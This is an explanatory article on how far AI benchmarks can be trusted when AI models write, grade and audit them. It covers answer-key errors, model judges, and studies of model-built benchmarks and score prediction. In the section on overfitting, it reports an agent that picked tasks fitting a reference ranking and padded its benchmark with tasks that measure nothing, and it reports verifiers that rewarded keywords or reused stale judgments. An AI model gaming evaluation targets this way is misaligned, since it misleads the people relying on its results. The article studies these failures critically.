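# Checking AI benchmarks when the checkers are also AI

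## What a benchmark is and how tests came to be tested

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to measure and compare AI models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to land surveying, where surveyors cut a horizontal groove into a surface to hold a level support, or bench, for a levelling rod, and measured heights from there. AI developers now quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models carry systemic risk.

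For a long time, people wrote the questions and the reference answers, and a simple program did the marking. AI models now help with all of this. They also look for mistakes in the reference answers and rate the quality of whole benchmarks, so how much a score can be trusted depends on several steps that most readers never see.

### From a question to a score

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, organised by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. One question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The answer key, which is the answer the benchmark counts as correct, is oganesson, an artificial element.

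For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), specialists wrote questions, each with an answer key and a short rationale, with a $500,000 prize pool as the incentive. The organisers tried each question on leading models and kept it only if the models failed. Reviewers then read the surviving questions in two rounds, though they did not have to verify a rationale in full if that would take more than five minutes. To score a new model, another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, compares each final answer with the key and marks it right or wrong. The published accuracy over N items is (1/N) Σ c_i, where c_i is 1 for an item marked right and 0 for an item marked wrong, so the noble-gas item is worth 0.04 of a percentage point.

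The task itself can be faulty. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes an audit in which FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for literature research, disputed this item. Laboratories have made only five atoms of oganesson, chemists predict that it would be a solid, and published figures for the noble gases in terrestrial matter leave it out. On an ordinary reading of the question, the answer is radon. In that case the key is wrong too, and a model that answers "radon" gets a false negative, meaning a correct answer marked wrong.

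The grader can fail even when the question and key are sound. A verifier (a program that marks answers) might compare text literally and reject "element 118" where the key has "oganesson". A model judge (an AI model that grades other models' answers) would probably accept "element 118", but it might also accept a well-written answer that is slightly wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revision of the exam, sorts the faults in its items by component. Some problems give too little information to determine a solution, some keys hold only part of the required answer, and some contradict the solution written to support them.

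The selection rule raises the share of wrong keys. Suppose that specialists submit 100 questions, 10 of them with wrong keys, and that the models correctly answer 60 of the 90 sound ones. The organisers drop those 60. All 10 faulty questions remain, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. The share of wrong keys therefore rises from 10% to 25%. When FutureHouse audited actual chemistry and biology questions, it found that published research directly contradicted around 30% of the keys. The organisers later reviewed a similar subset and estimated expert disagreement at about 18%.

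The last step is the claim that someone draws from the score. Phan and colleagues say that high accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam would show expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself show that a model can do research on its own. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) expresses the general point as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measured scores M of a set of models F support an inference I only together with assumptions A. Even an inference from the test items to similar unseen items has three conditions: the model must be independent of the test data, the items must be random draws from one population, and there must be enough of them. Humanity's Last Exam breaks the second condition by design, because its organisers chose questions that earlier models had failed. A score of 40% on it therefore does not mean that a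 model can answer 40% of the questions experts would ask. Inferences to other benchmarks, or to an ability in general, need more assumptions and more evidence.

### How the layers accumulated

The bottom layer, a benchmark that scores models, owes much to a funding problem. In 1966 the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert assigned students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. Such promises failed, and the US defence research agency DARPA could not easily tell whether the work it paid for was progressing. In the late 1980s, Freiesleben and Zezulka write, it adopted the Common Task Framework, which gave builders a concrete problem and shared data, then scored their systems on data they had not seen. Its first speech benchmark, in 1987, showed that the leading AI systems could not beat plain statistical methods, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI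 Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

Developers compete on public scores until a benchmark is saturated, meaning the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Programs now read the handwritten digits of MNIST, once used to test new methods, with about 99.87% accuracy. GLUE, a set of nine English-language tasks, appeared in 2018, and successors of a model called BERT passed the human score on it in 2019. Researchers then built the harder SuperGLUE, as Ni, Chen and colleagues (2025) relate in *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks*, which covers 283 benchmarks. The stated reason for building Humanity's Last Exam was that models scored above 90% on MMLU, a later popular benchmark. Nobody runs every model on every benchmark. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) gathered public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found scores for 23.3% of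 the possible model-benchmark pairs.

Benchmarks began using AI models as judges when they began asking for open-ended answers. The older automatic metrics BLEU and ROUGE count the word sequences that an answer shares with a reference text, so the answer "they postponed the session" gets almost no credit if the reference is "the meeting will happen later". Human readers judge such answers well, but they are slow and expensive. MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversations, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to grade replies, and Ni and colleagues report that its grades correlated highly with human judgments.

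A judge's verdicts can shift with the wording of its instructions, and judges have biases, so researchers built tests for them. They collect answers whose correct grades they already know, have the judge grade those answers, and count the matches. A judge that agrees with 180 of 200 known grades is 90% accurate on that test.

Researchers then began to evaluate the benchmarks themselves, a practice called meta-evaluation. One concern is contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or solutions in a model's training data, which raises scores without raising ability. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) recalls that researchers put test sets on the internet, although statistical theory called for keeping them locked away. Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 100 studies of benchmark faults and concluded that benchmarks need as much scrutiny as the models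 they measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) responds to similar complaints with advice for benchmark developers, such as defining the phenomenon before measuring it and using statistical methods to compare models. AI now does some of this scrutiny, as in FutureHouse's audit, which used an AI agent and a group of human experts.

Saturation and contamination both create demand for new questions, and expert-written questions are expensive, so developers began having models write them. To assess which models do this well, *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) scores them by how many of their items survive quality checks and how well those items separate strong models from weak ones. The stack now has five layers: a model under test, a judge of its answers, a test of the judge, a quality score for the benchmark, and a score for the model that wrote the benchmark.

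### Terms for judging a measurement

The checks in these layers look for different virtues, and a benchmark can have one without the others.

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Scores of 61, 62 and 61 on three runs of the same model are more reliable than scores of 48, 70 and 59. Scores are also more reliable when a test has more items. If a model can answer 60% of all questions of some kind, its score has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points on a random 100 of them and about 1 point on a random 2,500. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) also uses "reliability" to describe how consistently the model itself succeeds. The top five models on its simple tasks were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across families of four related prompts.

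A measurement can be reliable and wrong. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high shows 72 every morning for a person who weighs 70. Similarly, if a benchmark has wrong answer keys for 10 of its 100 questions, a model that answers every question correctly scores 90 on every run.

The scale still puts two people in the right order, because the error is the same for both. Something similar happened with ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when researchers rebuilt it by the original method, models did 11% to 14% worse on the new images but kept their ranking. ImageNet is therefore better evidence of how models rank than of how often each one errs. An error that affects some models more than others is more harmful. If a judge gives five extra points to answers in its own style, the models can end up in the wrong order, and repeating the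 test will give the same result.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A reading test might have 100 questions with four options each, 40 of which can be answered from common knowledge without the passage. A model that never sees the passages would answer those 40, guess about 15 of the other 60 correctly, and score about 55%. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) finds this problem at its worst in benchmarks presented as measures of general ability. It compares them to a museum in a Sesame Street storybook that claims to hold everything in the world. A finite set of particular tasks cannot represent "language understanding" in general, even if the answers are marked carefully.

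Criterion validity is the degree to which scores track an outcome outside the test. It is usually called predictive validity when the outcome comes later. Suppose three models score 90, 80 and 70 on a programming benchmark. The benchmark tracks client acceptance if clients accept 45%, 30% and 20% of the models' work, respectively, but not if they accept 20%, 30% and 25%. The research group Epoch AI made a similar comparison in November 2026, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Six models were given tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met its standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its index of benchmark scores. A high place on the index therefore does not imply that a model meets that standard. The finding does not show that the index ranks the six models wrongly, since all of them could fall short in the order of their index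 scores.

Discrimination is how well an item separates models that score high on the rest of the test from those that score low. Suppose six models score 90, 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40 on the other items. If only the top three get an item right, the correlation between getting it right and the other scores is 0.88. If only the bottom three get it right, the correlation is −0.88, and a wrong answer key is a likely reason. An item that every model gets right doesn't separate high scorers from low scorers.

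Rank correlation measures how closely two rankings of the same models agree, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose one benchmark ranks four models A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, C, B, D. The benchmarks agree on the order of five of the six possible pairs. Kendall's tau, a common version of rank correlation, is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, which here is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Spearman's rho is calculated from the differences in rank and gives 0.8 for the same lists, so readers need to know which one a paper reports.

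### Where the checking stops

Each of these checks compares something with a standard: answers with a key, a judge's verdicts with known grades, a new benchmark's ranking with an older one. A check is only as good as its standard, which may itself need checking. Adding another check extends this chain without ending it. In practice, the chain ends in an assumption that nobody examines, a circle of checks that depend on each other, or evidence from outside the chain.

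*BenchBench* has traces of all three. To check whether a model-written test ranks models properly, Zheng and colleagues compare its ranking with a reference ranking. The reference can be the ranking on the human-made benchmark that supplied the new test's subject matter, which assumes that the older benchmark ranks models correctly. It can also be a consensus ranking computed from scores on the generated tests, so that each test is judged by a standard the tests set collectively. Zheng and colleagues also had two people read about 150 of the 16,669 generated items for ambiguity and wrong answer keys. This check comes from outside the models, but it covers less than 1% of the items and concerns their soundness, not the abilities of the models that answer them.

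When AI models check one another, their agreement is easy to mistake for success. Ni and colleagues warn that leading models, used as judges, risk "circularly validating their own generative patterns". Agreement is weaker evidence when the checkers make the same mistakes. Two checkers that each miss 10% of faulty items will both miss 1% of them if their errors are independent, but 10% if they have the same blind spots, in which case the second checker adds nothing. Models trained on similar text, or descended from one another, may well be closer to the second case.

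A ten-kilogram weight of known mass would reveal the error in both scales. For AI models, the nearest equivalent is external ground truth, which is evidence of performance that comes from neither the benchmark nor the models that built or graded it. The work tasks that Hong used are an attempt to provide it. Such evidence is slower and more expensive to collect than another model's opinion, and people can get it wrong too, since someone at Epoch still had to decide what counts as an employee's standard. But its errors have a different origin from the models' errors, so when it agrees with the stack, the agreement is some evidence that the stack is right.

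## When models write the benchmarks

In tests of long engineering or research work, one task can take an AI agent half a day or more, and one run of a whole benchmark can cost tens of thousands of dollars. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give these figures in *EVALBUILDER* as a reason to have models build cheaper benchmarks. They add that experts have become a bottleneck, because someone must decide which behaviours to measure, write cases that separate real ability from shortcuts, and revise the test whenever a new kind of failure appears.

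Another advantage is that new questions avoid contamination for existing models, unless the model that wrote them copied them. Zheng and colleagues, whose *BenchBench* scores models on writing benchmarks, also point to confidentiality. A bank, for example, could have a model write questions from a summary of its internal documents without exposing the documents themselves. These advantages matter only if the questions are sound.

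### How BenchBench works

BenchBench starts from four human-made benchmarks, which cover computer science, mathematics, medicine and theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people believe or intend). Together they have nine variants, which differ in language (English or Chinese) and in whether they include images. A 2024 project also called BenchBench, which measures how well existing benchmarks agree, is unrelated.

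For each variant, Zheng and colleagues extract a "domain card" from the human-made questions, a structured file that lists topics and subtopics, typical terms, and language and format requirements. It also includes sample questions, which the models are told not to copy.

Designer models then write new questions from the card. Six models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, do this in every variant. Two more, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, also write questions for computer science in English. Each designer has quotas for topics, question formats, five levels of difficulty and the share of "adversarial" questions, which target likely mistakes. After each batch, a program counts what is missing and requests more, until the designer has written about 300 questions for the variant.

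A panel of ten models, or twelve for computer science in English, answers the questions. A program marks multiple-choice and numerical answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro grades most of the rest, about 22% of the responses in the final count. Another model judge receives each question with its answer key and a few of the panel's answers, and labels the question clean, ill-posed, ambiguous or wrongly keyed. The panel's answers help it detect a key that every model contradicts, but if those answers repeat the designer's mistake, the question looks clean.

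The designers wrote 16,669 items, and 14,893 of them, or 89%, survived the filters. The results go into a matrix with a row for each answerer a and a column for each designer g:

M(a, g) = (1/n) Σ z(a, i)

Here n is the number of designer g's surviving items on which answerer a has a score, and z(a, i) is a's score on item i. That score is 0 or 1 if a program graded the answer, and anything from 0 to 1 if the judge did. If a model gets 200 of 250 program-graded items right and averages 0.6 on another 50 graded by the judge, its entry is (200 + 30)/300, or about 0.77.

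### Which models write good questions

A row of the matrix describes a model's ability to answer, and a column describes the test that a designer wrote. Zheng and colleagues rate the designers mainly on the share of items that the filters removed and on the discrimination of the program-marked survivors. These are the pooled results for the six designers that worked on every variant:

| Designer | Items removed | Mean discrimination | Average share answered correctly |
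|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 | 83% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 | 84% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 | 81% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 | 84% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 14.1% | 0.189 | 81% |

The correlation between the share of items removed and mean discrimination is −0.62. Zheng and colleagues conclude that many tests look hard because their questions are invalid or ambiguous. The mechanism is plausible, since success on a question with a wrong answer key has little to do with ability. But the correlation comes from the six rows above, and six unrelated pairs of numbers would produce one at least this strong, in either direction, almost one time in five. Without GPT-5 mini, which is best on both measures, the correlation shrinks to −0.15.

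The correlation between answering ability and design ability is 0.37, which Zheng and colleagues take as a sign that writing tests is a separate skill. That may be true, but at most eight models both wrote and answered tests, and with so few, a correlation of 0.37 or stronger would appear by chance more than a third of the time. The ranking of the designers also changes with the subject. Qwen3-Next has the lowest discrimination overall but the highest, 0.434, on computer science in Chinese.

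The last column of the table is concerning because the method is meant to relieve saturation. These models answered more than 80% of the new questions correctly, even though they were not the strongest of their time.

The matrix can also show whether models do better on questions written by their own family, meaning models from the same developer. Zheng and colleagues take a model's average score on its own family's questions and subtract its average score on other families' questions. For computer science in English, the difference is +2.6 percentage points for OpenAI's models, −3.1 for Qwen's, −9.1 for Claude, and between 0 and +2 for the other five families.

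As Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, these gaps reflect question difficulty as well as favouritism, because a family that writes hard questions lowers its own score. The panel's results allow a rough correction. On program-marked items, the whole panel scored about 4 points lower on Qwen3-Next's questions than it averaged on the other designers' questions, which accounts for all of the Qwen models' apparent disadvantage. Claude's questions were only about 3 points harder for the panel, so about 6 points of Claude's gap remain unexplained. The family effects are modest overall, but a 3-point advantage is enough to reverse the ranking of two closely matched models.

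### The human check

So far, every judgment of the questions has come from a model or from statistics on models' answers. In the outside check, the two human readers rated each sampled question for ambiguity, correctness of the answer key, solvability and format, and marked whether it had a fatal flaw. Both readers finished labeling 146 questions, and at least one of them found a fatal flaw in five (3.4%).

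The two raters gave the same fatal-flaw label to 97.3% of the items. Yet Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, is only 0.32. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

The two figures are consistent because flaws were rare. Of the 146 items, the raters agreed that 141 had no fatal flaw and that one did. They disagreed on the other four, or 2.74%. Alpha compares this observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. Six of the raters' 292 labels were "fatal flaw", so two labels drawn at random would differ 4.04% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 2.74/4.04, or 0.32. If one rater had passed every item without reading it and the other had flagged three, they would have agreed on 98% of the items, compared with 97% for the real raters.

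The raters agreed less on the finer ratings, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Alpha was 0.02 for correctness of the key, −0.22 for format, −0.43 for solvability and −0.88 for ambiguity. A value near −1 means the raters disagreed systematically. This can happen if one rater gives almost every item a 5 and the other gives almost every item a 4, or if they read the scale in opposite directions. Zheng and colleagues sensibly rely on the fatal-flaw label alone, but that leaves no usable human measurement of whether the keys are correct, which matters most for scoring.

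The audit makes it unlikely that a large share of the generated questions is plainly unusable. If the 146 items were a simple random sample, five flaws would be compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 8%. But the sample was stratified by quality, so that range is only a guide.

The audit is too small to compare designers. With about 25 items for each, a designer with no flaws in the sample could still have them in a tenth of its questions. The audit also can't confirm that the automatic filters work. They removed 12.6% of Doubao's items, while the raters found no fatal flaw in the 22 they read. Across designers, the correlation between the two measures is 0.46, with a confidence interval from −0.57 to 1.00. Readers without the relevant expertise can't spot some wrong answer keys. FutureHouse found its contradicted keys in Humanity's Last Exam by searching the research literature, whereas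 Zheng and colleagues describe their two readers only as independent raters.

### Rewarding difficulty

Developers want harder questions when models saturate a benchmark, and several systems are designed to write them. *AutoSciBench* (2026) reports that its machine-written tests for science agents are harder than the human-made originals and also receive higher average quality scores in all three of its domains. Quality has to be measured separately because a wrong answer key also makes a question look hard. The same ambiguity affects BenchBench's adversarial questions. The theory-of-mind questions that Qwen3-Next wrote in Chinese lowered the accuracy of strong models by 62.1 points. Zheng and colleagues count this as effective design, but any wrong keys that the filter missed would also lower accuracy.

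*MetaBench-Harness* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent rewrite the program that generates the benchmark. In each round the agent, Claude Sonnet 5, reads the earlier programs, their questions and the results, then proposes changes. A model judge picks the best proposal, and the new program writes the next set of questions. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, the same model used as the agent, then take the test. The reward rises when their average score falls and when the gap between their scores grows.

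This process used the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, to make a much harder test. The score of DeepSeek-V3.1, which had no part in the process, fell from 90% to 32%, and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 83% to 14%. Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 check whether each task was reasonable, whether it measured the intended ability, and whether its verifier resisted wrong or manipulative answers. In the final round, 70% of the tasks passed all three checks, so faults in the other 30% may explain part of the fall in scores.

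Human reviewers checked a sample of these verdicts and agreed with Claude Opus 5 on 85% of those about reasonableness, but on only 68% of those about whether a task measured the intended ability. The model answered yes to the second question for about 80% of the final tasks. If the reviewers had also said yes 80% of the time, but at random, they would have agreed with the model 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. The human check may therefore add nothing to the model's opinion on whether tasks measure the intended ability, which is the property closest to construct validity.

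One of the programming tasks shows how a test can come to measure a different skill. It originally asked for a list of numbers that satisfies an equation. After nine rounds, it asked the model to trace a checking program and find an input that exploits a flaw in it. Auditing code is a useful skill, but a lower score on such tasks doesn't mean that a model has become worse at the original kind of problem.

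### Predicting scores from fewer questions

Researchers have also tried to make existing benchmarks cheaper to run by estimating a model's score on a long test from a few of its questions. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) found that 100 selected questions were enough to estimate a model's score accurately on MMLU, which has about 14,000. Such methods use earlier models' answers. If those answers show that nearly every model that solves one question also solves another, asking both adds little.

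Benchmark prediction works only when the new model resembles the old ones. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks, with complete results for at least 84 models on each. Each method used a new model's answers to only 50 questions. When the new models were selected at random from the whole group, the plain average on 50 random questions missed the true score by 4.8 points. A regression fitted to the earlier models' results on the same kind of sample cut the error to 2.9 points, and choosing the questions carefully added little.

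Zhang and colleagues then had the methods learn from the weaker half of the models and predict the scores of the top 30%. The plain average was off by 4.6 points, about as before, but the regression was now off by 13.6. The error of the best version of the *tinyBenchmarks* method rose from 3.3 to 4.7 points. Only one method still beat the plain average overall, with an error of 4.0 points. It predicts a model's answers to the questions the model wasn't asked, then corrects the result by its prediction error on the 50 questions the model was asked.

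The regression fails because it has learned which questions separate weak models from slightly better ones. A much stronger model can succeed and fail in a pattern that no earlier model had. This is a problem for anyone evaluating new models, since developers usually run a benchmark because the new model may be better than the old ones. *Scales++* (2025) calls the expectation that future models will fail like their predecessors a "fragile assumption", and instead selects questions by the cognitive demands of each task. This reduces the resources needed for selection by a factor of 18, with competitive accuracy.

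A model's scores on a few benchmarks can also predict its scores on others. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* finds that two underlying numbers per model account for more than 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks they share. In a realistic test on 27 models, the method learned only from models released before the one it was predicting. The median error on a model's other scores was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. In a separate test, the predictions ranked 92.1% of model pairs correctly when the true scores were at least five points apart, and 83.8% when closer pairs were included.

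The predicted score is the published one, which often comes from the model's own developer. If contamination raised that score, an accurate prediction will also be too high. In one experiment, GPT-5.5 saw the scores of five similar models and predicted a missing score. Its median error was 3.5 points when it saw the real names of the models and benchmarks and 4.7 when it did not, so part of its accuracy came from what it already knew about them.

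*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to predict a new model's benchmark score from other models' scores, even when the models have answered different questions. This is often the case. In one public collection of results, 59% of model pairs share no benchmark. The method turns each question and each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and it counts two models as similar if they give similar answers to similar questions. It then places the models on a map by similarity and predicts the new model's score from the scores of models on that map.

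The combined method of Helm and colleagues helps most when there is almost no data. On 18 tasks and 93 models, a score based on a single question per task was off by 29 points on average, and the combined method reduced this error to 13 points. With eight questions per task, it reduced the error from 9 points to 7. The method's mathematical guarantee assumes that the new model comes from the same population as the old ones. This assumption does not hold for a much stronger model.

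### Building a substitute for an expensive benchmark

Zhu and colleagues give the agents in EvalBuilder a more open task. Each agent must write new questions that rank models in the same order as an expensive existing benchmark, called the reference benchmark. The two reference benchmarks are SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks in which a model must fix reported problems in real software, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks on a computer's command line.

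The agent has 16 hours to write about 50 tasks and a verifier. It receives the reference scores of seven models and records of their attempts, and it can test its tasks on those seven as often as time allows. After each round, a program reports how well the new ranking matches the reference, and the agent revises its tasks or its verifier. Three more models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, stay hidden from the agent. After the agent submits its benchmark, a separate program collects new answers from all ten models and scores them with the agent's verifier.

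The main measure is pairwise accuracy:

PAcc = (1/|P|) Σ 1[(r̂_m − r̂_n)(r_m − r_n) > 0]

P is the set of model pairs with different scores on the reference, and |P| is the number of such pairs. The reference scores of models m and n are r_m and r_n, and their scores on the new benchmark are r̂_m and r̂_n. The term 1[…] is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If two models score 0.80 and 0.70 on the reference and 0.55 and 0.50 on the new benchmark, both differences are positive and the pair counts as correct. If both models score 0.50 on the new benchmark, the product of the differences is zero and the pair counts as wrong.

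Five agents built one benchmark for each reference, with these results:

| Reference | Agent | All pairs | Pairs of seen models | Pairs with an unseen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GLM-5.2 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPT-5.4 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
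| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.4 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| SWE-bench Verified | GLM-5.2 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.14 |

A random order of the models gets half the pairs right on average. Five of the ten benchmarks did no better, and the mean of all ten is 0.53. Even the best result, 0.69 for one of Claude Opus 4.7's benchmarks, is weak evidence of skill. Random orders of ten models have a standard deviation of about 0.12 in pairwise accuracy, so the best of ten random orders would typically reach about 0.69 too. Zhu and colleagues suggest that stronger coding models also build better benchmarks, but one run per agent and reference, with results this close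 to chance, is too little evidence to tell.

Part of the trouble may be that the ten models are hard to rank. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's substitute for SWE-bench Verified came within 3 points of the reference scores on average but ordered only 43% of the pairs correctly. That can happen only if many of the reference scores are close together. Rerunning SWE-bench Verified itself might therefore change the order of some pairs, so an accuracy of 1.0 may be impossible for any substitute.

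### Overfitting to the reference

Overfitting means tuning something so closely to the available data that it fits chance patterns and fails on new data. Seven models can be ranked in 5,040 orders, and 27 of these put at most two of the 21 pairs in the wrong order. An agent that tried random orders would therefore reach a pairwise accuracy of 0.90 about once in 187 attempts, without measuring anything. An agent that writes dozens of tasks and can keep or drop each one has far more than 187 combinations to try.

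DeepSeek-V4-Flash did something close to this with SWE-bench Verified. It wrote a large pool of tasks and picked nine whose scores agreed with the reference. The system rejected nine tasks as too few, so the agent added 31 on which, by its own account, the seven models all scored the same. Only the original nine of these 40 tasks affected the ranking. This version had a pairwise accuracy of 0.90 during construction, and so did the 50-task version the agent finally submitted. Accuracy fell to 0.55 when the same seven models answered the submitted questions again, and it was 0.32 for pairs that included an unseen model. Much of the agreement was lost even without new models because the agent had fitted its benchmark to one particular set of answers.

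DeepSeek-V4-Pro's substitute for SWE-bench Verified did better on new answers from the seven models, ordering 14 of 20 pairs correctly (0.70). But it ordered only 3 of the 22 pairs with an unseen model correctly (0.14), while random guessing would average 11. It ranked the unseen models nearly in reverse order, whereas the regression in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues only scored strong models inaccurately. A developer who had checked this benchmark only on familiar models would not have detected the problem.

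The best argument for Zhu and colleagues' test design is that fresh answers and hidden models exposed both failures, which the agents' own progress reports did not reveal. This protection is incomplete because Claude Opus 4.7, one of the three hidden models, also built two of the benchmarks. In at least one of GPT-5.4's runs, Kimi K2.6 had also been answering under an older version's name, so the agent had in effect already seen it.

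The verifiers had faults that a ranking score cannot reveal. GPT-5.4's verifier for its Terminal-Bench substitute had only six scoring rules, and it gave 0.1 to every answer on a task those rules didn't cover, right or wrong. Its verifier for the SWE-bench substitute rewarded keywords and suitable length. It still gave high scores when Zhu and colleagues submitted an empty function with the right keywords and some padding. Claude Opus 4.7's verifier for its own SWE-bench substitute stored some earlier judgments under each model's name and applied them to new answers without checking that the answers were the same. Claude's benchmark still has one of the better results in the table, at 0.60.

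Even a perfect score would show only that a new benchmark agrees with the reference, SWE-bench Verified, which has its own faults. These include tests that reject correct solutions and problems that models have seen in training. Suppose that model X is the better programmer, but model Y scores higher on SWE-bench Verified because it has memorised some of the published solutions. A new benchmark that ranks Y first would get credit for that pair, but an agent that wrote fresh, well-tested tasks and found that X was better would not.

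## Scoring benchmarks by how well they agree with one another

EvalBuilder's agents succeeded only if their new tests ranked models the way an older test did. Human developers often apply the same standard to their own work by running some models on both the new benchmark and an established one, then reporting the correlation between the results. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues call this practice benchmark agreement testing in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (2024). Their software package, the 2024 BenchBench, ranks benchmarks by their agreement with others and is unrelated to the BenchBench of Zheng and colleagues.

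Developers cite high agreement as evidence that a new benchmark measures an established ability, or that a cheap version can replace an expensive one. They also cite low agreement as evidence that a benchmark measures something new. Almost any result can therefore count in a benchmark's favour, unless the developer says beforehand which result to expect.

Two benchmarks can also agree closely without measuring the same ability. In 2021 Nelson Liu and colleagues found that many question-answering datasets agreed closely, and concluded that the field needed no more of them. Perlitz and colleagues warn against this kind of inference, because strong models tend to be strong at many tasks. Similarly, height correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren because both increase with age, but measuring a child's height doesn't test their vocabulary.

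### How the choice of models and reference changes the verdict

Perlitz and colleagues compared more than 40 benchmarks, using published results for over 200 models. They found that three choices developers often make without explanation can change whether benchmarks appear to agree.

How well two benchmarks agree depends partly on which models are compared. Suppose two benchmarks rank ten models and differ only in how they order the top five. One ranks them A, B, C, D, E and the other C, E, A, D, B. Over all ten models, the benchmarks order 39 of 45 pairs the same way, so Kendall's tau is 0.73. Among the top five, they agree on only four of ten pairs, and tau is −0.2. A developer could truthfully report 0.73 to readers who care only about the best models, even though −0.2 is the relevant figure for them.

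Real benchmarks show the same pattern. They agree less about models of similar rank than about models picked at random, and Perlitz and colleagues report that benchmarks almost never agree on the top three. Comparing only a few models also makes the measured agreement erratic. The correlation between MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the number of models compared.

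A benchmark's agreement score also depends on which reference it is compared with. AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, has a tau of 0.82 with Chatbot Arena but only 0.57 with MT-Bench, although both references are supposed to measure similar abilities. Under the pass mark of 0.7 that some researchers have used, AlpacaEval would pass against Chatbot Arena but not MT-Bench.

The third choice is the measure of correlation. Pearson correlation, which uses scores rather than ranks, was typically about 0.2 higher than Kendall's tau on the same data. A tau of 0.65 usually went with a Pearson correlation of about 0.77, so the same results could fail a threshold of 0.7 under tau and pass it under Pearson.

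Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten randomly sampled models and taking the average of many benchmarks as the reference. They also advise reporting agreement separately for closely ranked models. Following their recommendations on models, reference and measure cut the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10. This makes the results more reliable but not more valid, because an average of benchmarks keeps any fault they share.

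The pass mark has a similar limit because it depends on how other benchmarks score. A benchmark passes if its agreement with the reference is no more than one standard deviation below the average for other benchmarks. If agreement scores follow a bell curve, about 84% of benchmarks pass, however good or bad they are as a group.

Low agreement is also ambiguous, because noise alone can cause it. In classical test theory, the correlation between two tests can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If two benchmarks have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, their expected correlation is at most √0.56, or about 0.75, even if they measure exactly the same ability.

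### Why agreement does not carry along a chain

A new benchmark often becomes the reference for the next one. But when agreement is measured by correlation, benchmark A can agree with B, and B with C, even though A and C agree poorly.

Take each benchmark's scores, subtract their mean, and treat the result as an arrow with one coordinate for each model. The correlation between two benchmarks is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. If the angle from A to B is α and the angle from B to C is β, the angle from A to C can be as large as α + β. With a = cos α and b = cos β, the formula for the cosine of a sum gives the lowest possible correlation between A and C:

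r(A, C) ≥ ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

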